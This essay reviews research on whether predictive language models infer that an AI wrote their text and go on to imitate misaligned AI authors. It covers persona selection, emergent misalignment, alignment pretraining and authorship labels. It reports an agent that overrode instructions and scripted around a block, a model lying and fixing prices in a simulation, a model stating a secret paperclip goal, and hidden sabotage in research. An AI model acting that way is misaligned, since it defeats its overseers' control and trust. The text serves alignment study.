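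Whether a model's own output pushes it toward predicting an AI author depends on how the software picks tokens. If the software draws them in exact proportion to the model's probabilities, it introduces no bias toward either author. In the example, the predictor produces the predictable phrase 54% of the time, which raises the probability of an AI author from 10% to 16.7%. The other 46% of the time, it produces a less predictable phrase, which lowers the probability to 2.2%. Weighted by how often they occur, these two results average to the original 10%. Over a long text, the probability of an AI author approaches 100% in about a tenth of attempts and 0% in the rest.

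If the software instead always takes the most probable option, it picks the predictable phrase every time, and every attempt ends with an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues used this setting for the article that ended by naming "an AI writer". Milder settings, which favour probable tokens without always choosing the most probable one, are common because they make text more coherent. They also make an AI author more likely whenever predictable wording is more typical of AI than of people.

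Base models do respond to predictable text in roughly this way. When G. and Lindsey let the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web pages by drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its entropy stayed about level. When they favoured probable tokens, the entropy fell steadily. They also measured how a single token changes the entropy of the next prediction. If S is the token's surprise, −log P, the relation is approximately

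(H′ − H) / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and a and β are fitted constants. Tokens drawn in proportion to their probabilities have an average surprise of H, so the first term averages out to zero. In the base model, β was also close to zero. In the post-trained version it was strongly negative in the chat format, so the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

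The experiment confirms that a base model changes its predictions in response to its own output, and that the method of choosing tokens determines the direction of the change. Falling entropy does not show that the model believes an AI wrote the text, because the model may have learned only that the text is repetitive.

### Telling texts apart and imitating them

A model that imitated people perfectly would leave no evidence of itself for its later predictions to build on. Hubinger and colleagues therefore compare how well the same model can produce realistic text with how well it can tell its own text from real text. Evidence that a model wrote the text accumulates if the model is better at telling them apart, but its output should not reveal this if it is better at producing realistic text. As with disguised prompts, they expect checking to be easier than producing, which makes the first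 case more common, though they accept that producing is easier for some kinds of problem.

A single network can recognise flaws in its own text because many of them become visible only after it has written them. It would avoid a flaw that it could recognise before choosing the next token. But it may start on a line of proof that looks promising and fails twenty lines later, or give a character a brother in one chapter whose existence contradicts the next. By then, the text is already in the context, and the model can only continue it.

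An experiment by Desai and colleagues supports the claim that recognising an author is easier than imitating one. They gave Opus 5.5 the names of Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each. There were 166 accounts that the model had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments. When it read its own imitations of these accounts, it named the intended account for at least one of the two comments in only 74 cases (45%), so for most of the people it could recognise, it did not write an imitation that it could attribute to them.

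Laubrock's chat messages are a partial counterexample, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 nearly always labelled messages they had written as human. But human readers in a separate experiment ranked the AI messages above the human ones in 82% of pairs, so the imitations were far from perfect, and Opus 4.6's confidence ratings show that it had detected some of the difference. Very short texts also provide little evidence of who wrote them. Someone who wants superhuman research usually wants many pages, which give a model much more evidence for detecting its own writing.

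But the loop need not lead to a very capable author. Bland phrasing and mistakes suggest an ordinary AI about as capable as the model itself, unless the prompt also requires more advanced work.

### Recognising an AI when asked and writing as one unasked

Nearly all the impressive results come from assistants answering a question about authorship. The 2023 argument instead requires that a model's estimate of the author shape what it writes when it continues a document. A model can do one without the other. Laubrock's models gave wrong answers about texts that their internal states distinguished clearly, so a model that fails the question might still use the information when it writes. A model that answers correctly after a page of reasoning might never make that inference while it writes the next sentence of an essay.

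G. and Lindsey found direct signs that a model's explicit verdict on who wrote a text is separate from its unprompted reaction to its own text. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. They could reverse this report by altering the model's stored record of the question after the answer was complete. The report stayed the same when they applied only the part of the change that lay in the model's representations of surprise and entropy. The model was therefore not basing its report on these signals, which accompany its unprompted reaction.

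A base model given three paragraphs of typical chatbot prose will probably write a fourth, but it could do this by matching the vocabulary, without inferring that an AI wrote them. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe would require the inferred author to affect the substance of the text, meaning which ideas it proposes, which errors it contains and whose aims it serves. The chess models came closest to this when they played worse after inferring that the players were weak. None of the studies of human and AI authorship tested whether a base model that infers an AI author goes on to reason, or to deceive, as it expects an AI would.

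## How likely the predicted AI author is to be misaligned

When a predictive model infers that an AI is writing, the danger depends on what kind of AI it predicts. Most of the AI text in its training data comes from assistants that answer questions or sell services, and imitating one of those is no more dangerous than using it. The model might predict a misaligned author for two reasons. It may infer that a malign AI exists, or will exist by the date in the prompt, and that this AI wrote the text for its own purposes. Or it may have learned from novels, films and essays that the AI in this kind of text usually turns out to be malign, and continue the text accordingly.

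### A real manipulator or a stock character

The 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is mostly about a real manipulator. They describe a prompt in which a full solution to alignment appears one year from now. The predictor may conclude that a deceptive AI produced the "solution" to manipulate whoever is querying the predictor.

To conclude that the author is a misaligned AI, a predictor has to reason about whether such an AI could exist in the real world, what goals it would have, and whether it could produce the evidence in the prompt. The predictor could do this using facts about how developers train AI systems, even if it had never read a story about evil robots.

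A predictor can imitate a misaligned AI from fiction even if no real one exists. If a prompt begins with a superintelligence's first message to humanity, the predictor will continue it the way such messages usually go, and nearly all of them come from fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differs from other assistants and started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from such writing.

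The prompt had already established that there was a secret goal, so the sample is evidence about which goal the model produced, not about how often it would have a secret goal. However, Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world and make paperclips.

Deleting science fiction from the training data would change the stock character. It would have much less effect on the probability the model assigns to a real manipulator, because a well-informed predictor could still infer that one might exist. Good behaviour by real AI systems should make a manipulator less probable, but it would not necessarily change what the model predicts will happen in a text that reads like a thriller.

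### Safe only if the future was already safe

If the predictor is accurate, the probability it assigns to a misaligned author will roughly match the proportion of future AIs that are misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that conditioning it without some further precaution would not reduce the overall risk from AI.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Let q be the probability that the powerful AIs of the future are misaligned. Suppose that one of these AIs writes every answer the user gets, that a malign answer causes a disaster and that an aligned answer prevents one. If the predictor correctly identifies which future is coming, it gives aligned answers only in futures where the AIs are aligned anyway, so the risk stays at q. If it is uncertain but well calibrated, a share q of its answers are malign whichever future is coming, so the risk is still q. Its answers prevent disaster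 in a share q(1 − q) of all futures, but cause disaster in an equal share that would have been fine.

If people write some of the answers, and those answers also prevent the disaster, the risk falls to aq, where a is the share written by an AI. If q is 20% and people write half the answers, the risk would be 10%. Most of the proposed remedies are meant to reduce a.

A user could also try to reduce q by describing a safer world in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts in which the major laboratories have adopted a safer way of building AI, cooperate more closely and test their systems more thoroughly than in reality. This seems to require the user to know a safer way already, in which case they could build AI that way instead. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the prompt might contain only news reports that some technique works, with few details. These reports should raise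 the probability that the predictor assigns to the technique working, unless it was already sure that the technique fails. In that case, it would infer that the reports are mistaken or that somebody is manipulating them. Each added report also makes the prompt less probable, which brings it closer to the spoofing floor. Hubinger and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a backstop, in case a prompt meant to produce a human author produces an AI after all.

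The arithmetic assumes that the predictor's predictions about AI are accurate. A predictor trained on too many warnings about AI might predict misaligned authors even in a world where real AIs would be harmless, and using it would create a danger that wasn't there before. A predictor that underestimated the chance of misalignment would imitate aligned authors even where the real ones would be misaligned. If it were also capable enough to do the work, it would help in exactly the futures that need help. So what a model's training data leads it to predict about AIs matters a great deal, as does whether developers can change that.

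### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A base model's alignment prior is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it produces when prompted to act as a given character, such as an AI. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, suggested that people may be making this prior worse by writing about the dangers of AI. He writes in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a model trained to predict essays about powerful AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. He wants developers to change the training and does not ask people to stop writing. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

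The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, describes how a language model could come to imitate a misaligned AI. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model learns early on that the Assistant is an AI, so it fills in the rest of the character from the AIs it has read about, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Researchers who examined a model's internal activity found that patterns associated with chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa were often active while it talked to users.

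The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The persona selection model explains this change as an inference about character, because someone who inserts security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The broad change does not occur when users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, since doing what they ask is not a sign of malice.

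If prompts work in the same way, a single suspicious detail could change everything a predictor infers about the author. A user who pastes in sloppy or dishonest work and asks for a brilliant continuation may get one that is brilliant but also dishonest. The experiments changed the models' parameters, though, and Marks and colleagues think treating such training simply as conditioning goes too far.

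They also raise the possibility, which matters for long documents, that the model is predicting a story in which a sincere, helpful assistant later becomes corrupted. The misalignment would come from the plot, and the character's early behaviour would not reveal it. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, and doubt that the existing evidence settles the question.

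### Training models on different stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Turner's hypothesis by training four language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and comparing them. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of better and longer text. The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

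The first model read unfiltered text. For the second, software removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned intelligent non-human characters in a negative way. The researchers replaced the removed documents, about 9% of the pretraining data, with repeats of the remaining ones. The other two models read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs choosing the misaligned action in a high-stakes decision, while the other's showed them choosing the aligned action, often after considering the alternative. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

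To measure the alignment prior, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios from texts about AI safety. Each offered an aligned and a misaligned action, and the misaligned one would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by keeping it running or giving it more resources. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers gave the models each scenario after a line such as "You are an AI assistant", had them choose an action, and averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt.

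They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those scenarios test whether the effect extends to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
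| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered text and misalignment stories | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered text and alignment stories | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% may mean only that the model made no clear prediction about what an AI would do. It is not evidence that an ordinary base model schemes in nearly half of its outputs.

The alignment stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out scenarios. The fall from 40% to 6% on those scenarios is the more impressive result, because the model trained on about 2,800 documents for each matched scenario and could nearly have memorized the answers. But a single model wrote all the scenarios, in the same format and about the same risks.

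There is less evidence for the pessimistic half of Turner's hypothesis, that stories about misaligned AI make models more misaligned. The misalignment stories raised the rate by six points on the matched scenarios and had no effect on the held-out ones, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so many warnings about AI that more of them add little. The filtered model did much better than the unfiltered one, but its filter had removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the warnings. The model may have chosen well because it knew little about AI and answered as a decent person would. Tice and colleagues note that it probably did not know the considerations that make deception attractive to an AI.

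The filter removed text *about* AI, regardless of who wrote it. This differs from removing text written *by* AI, because a corpus free of one kind could still contain the other.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the matched scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with alignment stories. The model with misalignment stories ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

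The alignment stories also worked when they were added only at the end of training. Models trained on them in an extra stage covering the last 1% of training made misaligned choices in 15.2% of cases after post-training, close to the 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. On seven tests of general ability, models trained on the stories scored two to four percentage points lower on average. The stories did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

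These are small models, roughly as capable as Llama 2 from 2023, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run of each. Choosing between two described actions is also much simpler than writing a research paper or acting through a computer. The most important limit for the 2023 argument is that the prompt specified an "AI assistant", and a model could predict that assistants are obedient but superintelligences are ruthless. Tice and colleagues have released their models and scenarios, so anyone could repeat the test with a prompt that names a superhuman AI.

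### Does the effect last?

Claude took the question about the successor from *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, which doubts that such stories matter much. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training has far more influence than pretraining. For example, Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. The group expects post-training on difficult tasks to become more important, and to produce AIs that care about succeeding and treat everything else as a constraint.

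Their main empirical example is a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a reward, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more on a difficult task. But every kind of further training on the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, and only training on the format of its answers left much of it in place.

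This is a good objection to worrying about finished assistants, but it has less force against the 2023 argument, which is about models that have had no post-training or that developers deliberately keep as predictors. Nothing later corrects what pretraining taught these models about AI. If AI Futures Project is right that training on hard tasks will produce ruthless AIs, an accurate model should predict such authors in the future. The objection would then weaken the case that the model imitates a stock character, but strengthen the case that it imitates a real misaligned AI.

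Other experiments give conflicting results on how long these effects last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. The advantage was gone after 5,000 samples of unrelated training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the effect survived more than two million conversations. The amount of text may explain the difference, since their models were trained on about a thousand times as many tokens of synthetic documents.

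In August 2026, a third team, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, tried to put the desired character directly into pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they had a model write short first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment judged its document by a written set of values. A special marker before each comment linked it to the assistant that the model being pretrained would later play.

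The comments had a greater effect in the larger of the two models tested. On moral dilemmas not covered in training, they reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 18 points in one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards, but the difference suggests that a null result in a small model is weak evidence about a larger one.

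The two pretraining studies differ on timing. Minder and colleagues found no improvement on the dilemmas when the model read the comments only near the end of pretraining, whereas adding stories late worked well for Tice and colleagues. Late training may have been enough for Tice and colleagues because their test scenarios were closer to their synthetic documents. Or a model may learn a story about what AIs do more quickly than a set of values spread across comments on unrelated web pages.

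The benefit on the dilemmas also required what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training uses answers in the voice of the character from pretraining. With ordinary answers, the assistant did not take on that character's values. Later training on chemistry texts weakened the values in every model, though models trained on the comments from the start stayed ahead. This suggests that good characters in a pure predictor's training data help only if the prompt leads the model to predict them. A model that can imitate a well-behaved assistant could still predict a different author when a user asks for the work of a superintelligence.

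Anthropic already uses a form of this idea. Marks and colleagues say it has trained models on stories of AIs behaving admirably, in a separate stage after pretraining. They recommend doing more of this for traits that fictional AIs seldom have, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

### The case for a benign author

Nearly all the AI-written text in a training corpus comes from ordinary assistants, and most of it is harmless. The same now holds for superhuman work in mathematics. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supervised the systems that produced the proofs of 2026, and people or proof checkers examined many of the results. When a predictive model is asked for a proof of another open problem, its training data therefore supports predicting a similar author.

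One internal model wrote all 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, so they are closer to a single observation of one author than to independent samples of what superhuman authors do. If none of them contains a deliberate flaw, that is strong evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about the AIs of 2030. The same result from 722 independent samples would put the rate of sabotage below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

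Good behaviour is also ambiguous. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that a model starting post-training could take the AI assistant to be either a truly aligned character or a deceptive one biding its time. Both would be equally likely to give the answers used in training, so those answers leave the odds between them unchanged and can't correct a wrong guess. Millions of helpful conversations are therefore good evidence against an openly hostile AI, but very weak evidence against a deceptive one.

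### The case for a malign author

In an appendix to the same paper, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compare what models read about current chatbots with what they read about future superintelligence. The examples of chatbots in pretraining data are overwhelmingly of aligned ones, though expert discussion focuses on how easily users can trick them into breaking their rules. Writing about superintelligence focuses on misalignment. If AI improves gradually, Brazilek and Tidmarsh expect a model to base its predictions about the next system on the record of current ones. After a sudden jump in ability, that record might contain no similar system, and a model that still relies on imitation might draw on the writing about superintelligence instead.

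Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue this without having counted the texts, but their argument closely fits the 2023 problem, because a user who asks for work far beyond any existing system creates such a jump inside the prompt. There are many real precedents for a proof like those of 2026 but none for a complete plan for controlling a superintelligence, and most of the AIs that a model's training data describes in that setting are fictional or feared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also cite a study of an earlier Claude model. When researchers asked the model about itself, one of the most active patterns inside it represented an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity.

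The behavior of real AI systems is also evidence that a predicted AI author could be misaligned. AI Futures Project describes a coding agent from the company Replit that changed a critical file after its users had told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a script to get around the block and then tried to persuade people to make the change for it.

Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business as profitably as possible. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

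Ignoring an instruction or lying in a negotiation is far less extreme than plotting against humanity. But for someone who wants superhuman research, an AI that does whatever gets the task done may be a more likely danger than one that plots. An author that cheats when a task is too hard might invent an experiment or use confident prose to hide a gap in a proof, so the user could receive a false solution even if the author isn't a malign superintelligence.

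### Can a poor imitation do harm?

A predictor may be much less capable than the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues accept that such a predictor would get some of a superintelligence's output wrong, but argue that even its best guess could be quite dangerous. They add that even hundreds of people doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence could pose an existential risk. For most of the paper, they assume that reading what a predictor expects a malign superintelligence to write is always fatal. This is a cautious assumption for planning, and they give no evidence that it holds for a weak predictor.

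A reasonable reply is that a model doesn't gain abilities by imitating a more capable author, just as a beginner who tries to play like the world chess champion still loses. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about the Assistant, which may have a capable character's intentions but can perform no better than the model's own abilities allow. A model that can't work out how to manipulate an expert can only write what it thinks manipulation looks like, which may be a villain's speech. The paperclip sample was like this, with the secret goal stated plainly in reasoning that the researchers could read.

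But a model imitating a misaligned AI can do damage without being as capable as that AI, because it can be easy to get something harmful past a reader. The model might leave a security hole in a long program, omit the experiment that contradicts its conclusion, or give a plausible reason for recommending that a safety check be switched off. The models that showed emergent misalignment had learned to write insecure code, and they were far weaker than those of late 2026. A model that acts through a computer can also do harm without persuading anybody. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a predicted AI might try to hack the machines it runs on.

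The reply is most convincing for weak models, which couldn't produce superhuman research anyway. As a predictor becomes able to write work that its readers can't fully check, it also becomes able to write flaws that they can't find. The two abilities need not grow together, and a model could be excellent at proofs but bad at deceit. Its users could rely on that weakness only if they knew about it.

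### Why no single percentage is justified

The probability of a misaligned author is an average over every kind of AI that the predictor considers:

P(misaligned | AI author, prompt) = Σ P(k | AI author, prompt) × P(misaligned | k, prompt)

Here k stands for a kind of AI, such as a supervised system of 2026 or a superintelligence of 2050. The prompt affects both factors. Suppose the predictor assigns probability only to these two kinds, and gives the supervised system a 2% chance of being misaligned (all figures are invented). One prompt is for a proof like those of 2026, and the predictor assigns a 98% probability that a supervised system wrote it. A second prompt is for a complete alignment solution from 2050, and the predictor assigns a 90% probability that a superintelligence wrote it.

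| Chance that the superintelligence is misaligned | Proof in the style of 2026 | Alignment solution from 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 45% |

The probability the predictor assigns to a superintelligence being misaligned hardly affects the answer for the proof, but it almost entirely determines the answer for the alignment solution. It is also the probability with the least evidence behind it. No superintelligence exists to observe, and specialists who have thought about the question for years disagree.

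The experimental percentages can't be used to estimate how likely the predicted AI author is to be misaligned. The 45% and 9% that Tice and colleagues measured are shares of forced choices between two actions, while a model writing freely has many other options. They also come from models whose training data differed by about 1%. Any such figure applies to one model and one way of asking, and would have to be measured again for the next model.

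Developers could try to measure how often a particular base model imitates a misaligned author by sampling many continuations of a prompt and counting the bad ones. This would catch authors who cheat crudely or announce their plans, but it would miss any who hide a flaw well enough to deceive the people counting. The measured rate could therefore only be a minimum for the most dangerous kind of author.

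## Labelling training documents with their source and author

A predictor has to infer who is writing because most of its training text comes without that information. Developers usually discard a page's address and date before training, although their crawlers record the address and the time of copying. They could keep these details as source labels and also label whether a human or an AI wrote the page. A user who wanted human work could then put a "human" label in the prompt, instead of hoping the model infers from the prose that the writer is human.

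### From label to prediction

The method has three steps. The developer attaches a label to each document, trains the model on text and labels together, and lets the user choose the label when prompting. Without a label, the model has to average over all the labels the text might have had:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, label) × P(label | text)

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise P(Reddit | text), so the model continues in that style. If the user supplies the source label, the second factor drops out of the formula, and the style of the text no longer changes which source the model predicts. A "human" label should similarly stop an impressive opening from shifting the prediction towards an AI author.

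Hubinger and colleagues proposed labels that contain an address and a date, partly so that users could request a page from a particular site on a future date. They would insert the labels at random points in the text, with the fields in random order, a design they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. With two more fields for authorship, an invented training document might look like this:

> The bridge at Harrow Mill carried carts until 1903, when a flood brought down the middle arch. *(Label. Date: 14 March 2019. Site: Harrow Mill History Society. Author: Ruth Calder. Written by: human.)* The parish paid for a wooden replacement, which lasted eleven years.

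From this document, the model learns to predict the label from the first sentence and to predict the last sentence from the label. Each label would begin with a reserved symbol. If the software strips that symbol from ordinary web pages, nobody can add a false label by typing one into a page.

### Reading out the predicted author

The same design lets a user check partway through an answer which author the model predicts. The user inserts the opening symbol, reads the probabilities of "human" and "AI" in the authorship field, then deletes the symbol and lets the model continue. A program could do this every few paragraphs and stop the model if the probability of "AI" gets too high.

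Labels work well only if they appear at random points in documents. If they appeared only at the end, the model would treat the symbol that marks them as evidence that the document was over. Asking about the author in ordinary text has a similar problem, since the line "This article was written by" may itself be evidence of an AI author when it comes late in an article. A symbol that appears equally often in every kind of text doesn't give the model this kind of evidence.

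The label the user reads, however, is the model's prediction, which can differ from the true author. If the developer labelled the training data with an AI-text detector, the model learns to predict the detector's outputs. It may then assign a high probability to the label "human" for AI text that the detector misses.

Hubinger and colleagues listed as an open question whether labels on AI-written training text could reveal when a model is predicting another model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a pretraining experiment with such labels. The existing evidence comes from work on machine translation and on labels for other properties of text.

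### Labels in machine translation

Translation researchers have labelled machine-written sentences for years. To get more training data, they take real sentences in the target language and have a program translate them back into the source language. These pairs are useful but contain machine errors, so some researchers put a tag in front of the machine-written sentences.

The benefits of tagging varied between studies. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), tags raised English–German translation quality by 1.88 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) found no significant gain from a similar tag. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a much larger project, found that tags helped, and that separate tags for different kinds of synthetic data seemed to help more.

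*Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a model trained to label sentences as either originally French or translated into French. It was right for 83% of the training sentences. On test sentences, it recognised 89% of the original French but also classed 51% of the human translations as original. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore learn to identify where text came from, but it may be much less reliable on new text.

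### Labels in language models

Gao, Wettig and colleagues trace the labelling of language models' training documents to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put "control codes", such as the source site, before each document (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025). In 2023, Korbak and others used tokens to label text as good or bad, based on automatic scores. Castillo and colleagues report that this method reduced undesirable output, even under hostile prompts, without reducing the models' performance on other tasks.

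Gao and colleagues' method, MeCo, puts the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training, then uses plain documents for the last 10% so that the model also works without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers had the resources for only one run of each.

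Labels also changed what the model wrote. Giving it Wikipedia's address made toxic text several times less likely. On a test of common sense, the model scored 7.3 points higher with the address of a trivia site than with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also influenced the output. The model had presumably learned what the words in an address tend to indicate, which suggests that users could combine labels in ways that never appeared in the training data.

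The average score stayed at 56.7% when Gao and colleagues replaced every site's name with a random string, so the faster learning didn't depend on the words in the names. They conclude that labels help by grouping documents that belong together. Authorship labels could probably be any symbols, as long as the developer used them consistently.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) got less from labels in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests. With full web addresses as labels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. Labels for topic and format didn't speed up learning, but were effective for steering what the model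 wrote.

The same study tried to strengthen a label's influence by exaggerating the difference it makes to the model's prediction:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The scores are the raw values that the software converts into probabilities. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the label, and the researchers mostly used 1.5. They note that the results are no longer faithful probabilities when γ is above 1. A user who raised γ above 1 for a "human" label would get text that is more typical of the label than real human text is, and could no longer treat it as a forecast of what a human would write.

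Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a more serious drawback. They generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars and trained some models with labels that identified the grammar. They then gave the models the start of a sentence, without labels, to complete. With five symbols, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the sentences correctly, and one trained with full labels completed none correctly. With 25 symbols, the two were about equal (82% and 83%). Probes confirmed that the models trained with labels had become worse at inferring the grammar from short prompts.

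A model that has relied on authorship labels may likewise be bad at inferring the author from a short prompt without one. That does no harm if the user always supplies a label, but it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict when the user forgets.

None of these methods trained the model to predict the labels. Gao and colleagues excluded labels from the training penalty because including them slightly reduced test scores. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues placed labels after the text and trained the model to predict them. With the most helpful labels, the model matched ordinary training using 20% fewer tokens. When prompted with the symbol that opens the label, one model predicted two-digit quality scores very accurately. The 2023 design requires a similar prediction, but of authorship and at random points in the text, rather than of quality at the end.

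### When the text contradicts the label

If a user asks for superhuman work and labels the author as human, the label may conflict with the text. Labels and text nearly always agree in ordinary training, so the model gets little practice in deciding which to rely on when they conflict. After several pages, the model may be able to infer so much about the author from the text that the label adds almost nothing, and it could learn to ignore the label.

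Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their labels entered through a separate part of the network, which the text couldn't alter. They also spliced together pieces of different documents, so that the earlier text was little help in predicting what followed and the model had to rely on the labels. Their 3-billion-parameter model had 844 possible labels, derived from patterns in another model's internal activity as it read the text. The labels steered the model more strongly than prompts steered comparable models, and kept working against prompts optimised to counteract them.

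These labels describe the content of the next passage, and nobody has tested the design with author labels. Developers could adapt it by splicing together human and AI passages and labelling each change of author, which would teach a model to follow the label even after pages of AI prose. But a "human" label could still be wrong, and the model would learn from its training data how often that happens.

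### Where authorship labels could come from

Web addresses are easy to collect, but few pages are labelled as human-written or AI-written. Authors and publishers could add these labels, but most don't. By Saad and Ting's estimates, disclosures would have labelled only about 1.5% of the AI-assisted astronomy papers from 2025, even if every disclosure was accurate.

A signed provenance record is harder to forge. Under the C2PA standard, developed by a coalition including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, software attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. Anyone can check whether the file or the record has changed since the signing. The signature proves who vouched for the record, but the signer could still be mistaken or lying. The standard is mainly useful for images, audio and video, and a crawler that reduces a page to plain text will usually lose the record.

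An AI company can instead put a watermark into the choice of words. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about 50% of the time, so 200 tokens of human text will contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million human texts.

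Editing weakens this evidence quickly. If someone rewrites half of those 200 tokens, the expected number of favoured ones falls to 120. A threshold low enough to catch that text would wrongly flag more than two million out of every billion human-written pages. A watermark also works only if the company that runs the model adds it and gives developers a way to check for it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

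| Source of the label | Coverage | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Authors and publishers who choose to declare | Undeclared AI text looks human |
| Signed provenance record | Files from participating software and publishers | The signer may be wrong, and copying can remove the record |
| Watermark | Text from participating AI companies | Editing, translation and short texts hide it |
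| Detector | Almost any text of sufficient length | Misses some AI text and flags some human text |

Detectors have the widest coverage, and the best ones now miss only about 3% of AI text in tests. Even with good detection, a developer still has to decide how to use the text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, separated generated from human text almost perfectly in one collection about financial risk, but found that identifying a text's source is a separate problem from identifying useful training text.

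Declarations, provenance records and watermarks mostly establish that an AI was involved. Text without them may still be AI-written, so an accurate scheme needs a third label, "unknown", for much of the recent web. Developers could safely apply the label "human" to pages that a crawler copied before 2020. But if nearly all documents with that label were old, the model might learn that "human" means "old", and a prompt for human research from 2027 would combine labels that rarely or never appeared together in training.

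### Why a few false labels matter

Hubinger and colleagues wanted every label in the training data to be as genuine as possible. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. A "human" label multiplies the odds of an AI author by

P("human" label | AI author) / P("human" label | human author)

The table assumes that all human documents have the right label, so the first factor is the only source of error. As in the earlier invented example, AI systems write 24% of documents, and the requested quality is either 10 or 1,000 times as common in AI documents as in human ones. The table gives the probability that an AI wrote a text of that quality despite its "human" label.

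| Share of AI documents labelled "human" | Quality 10 times as common in AI text | Quality 1,000 times as common in AI text |
|---|---|---|
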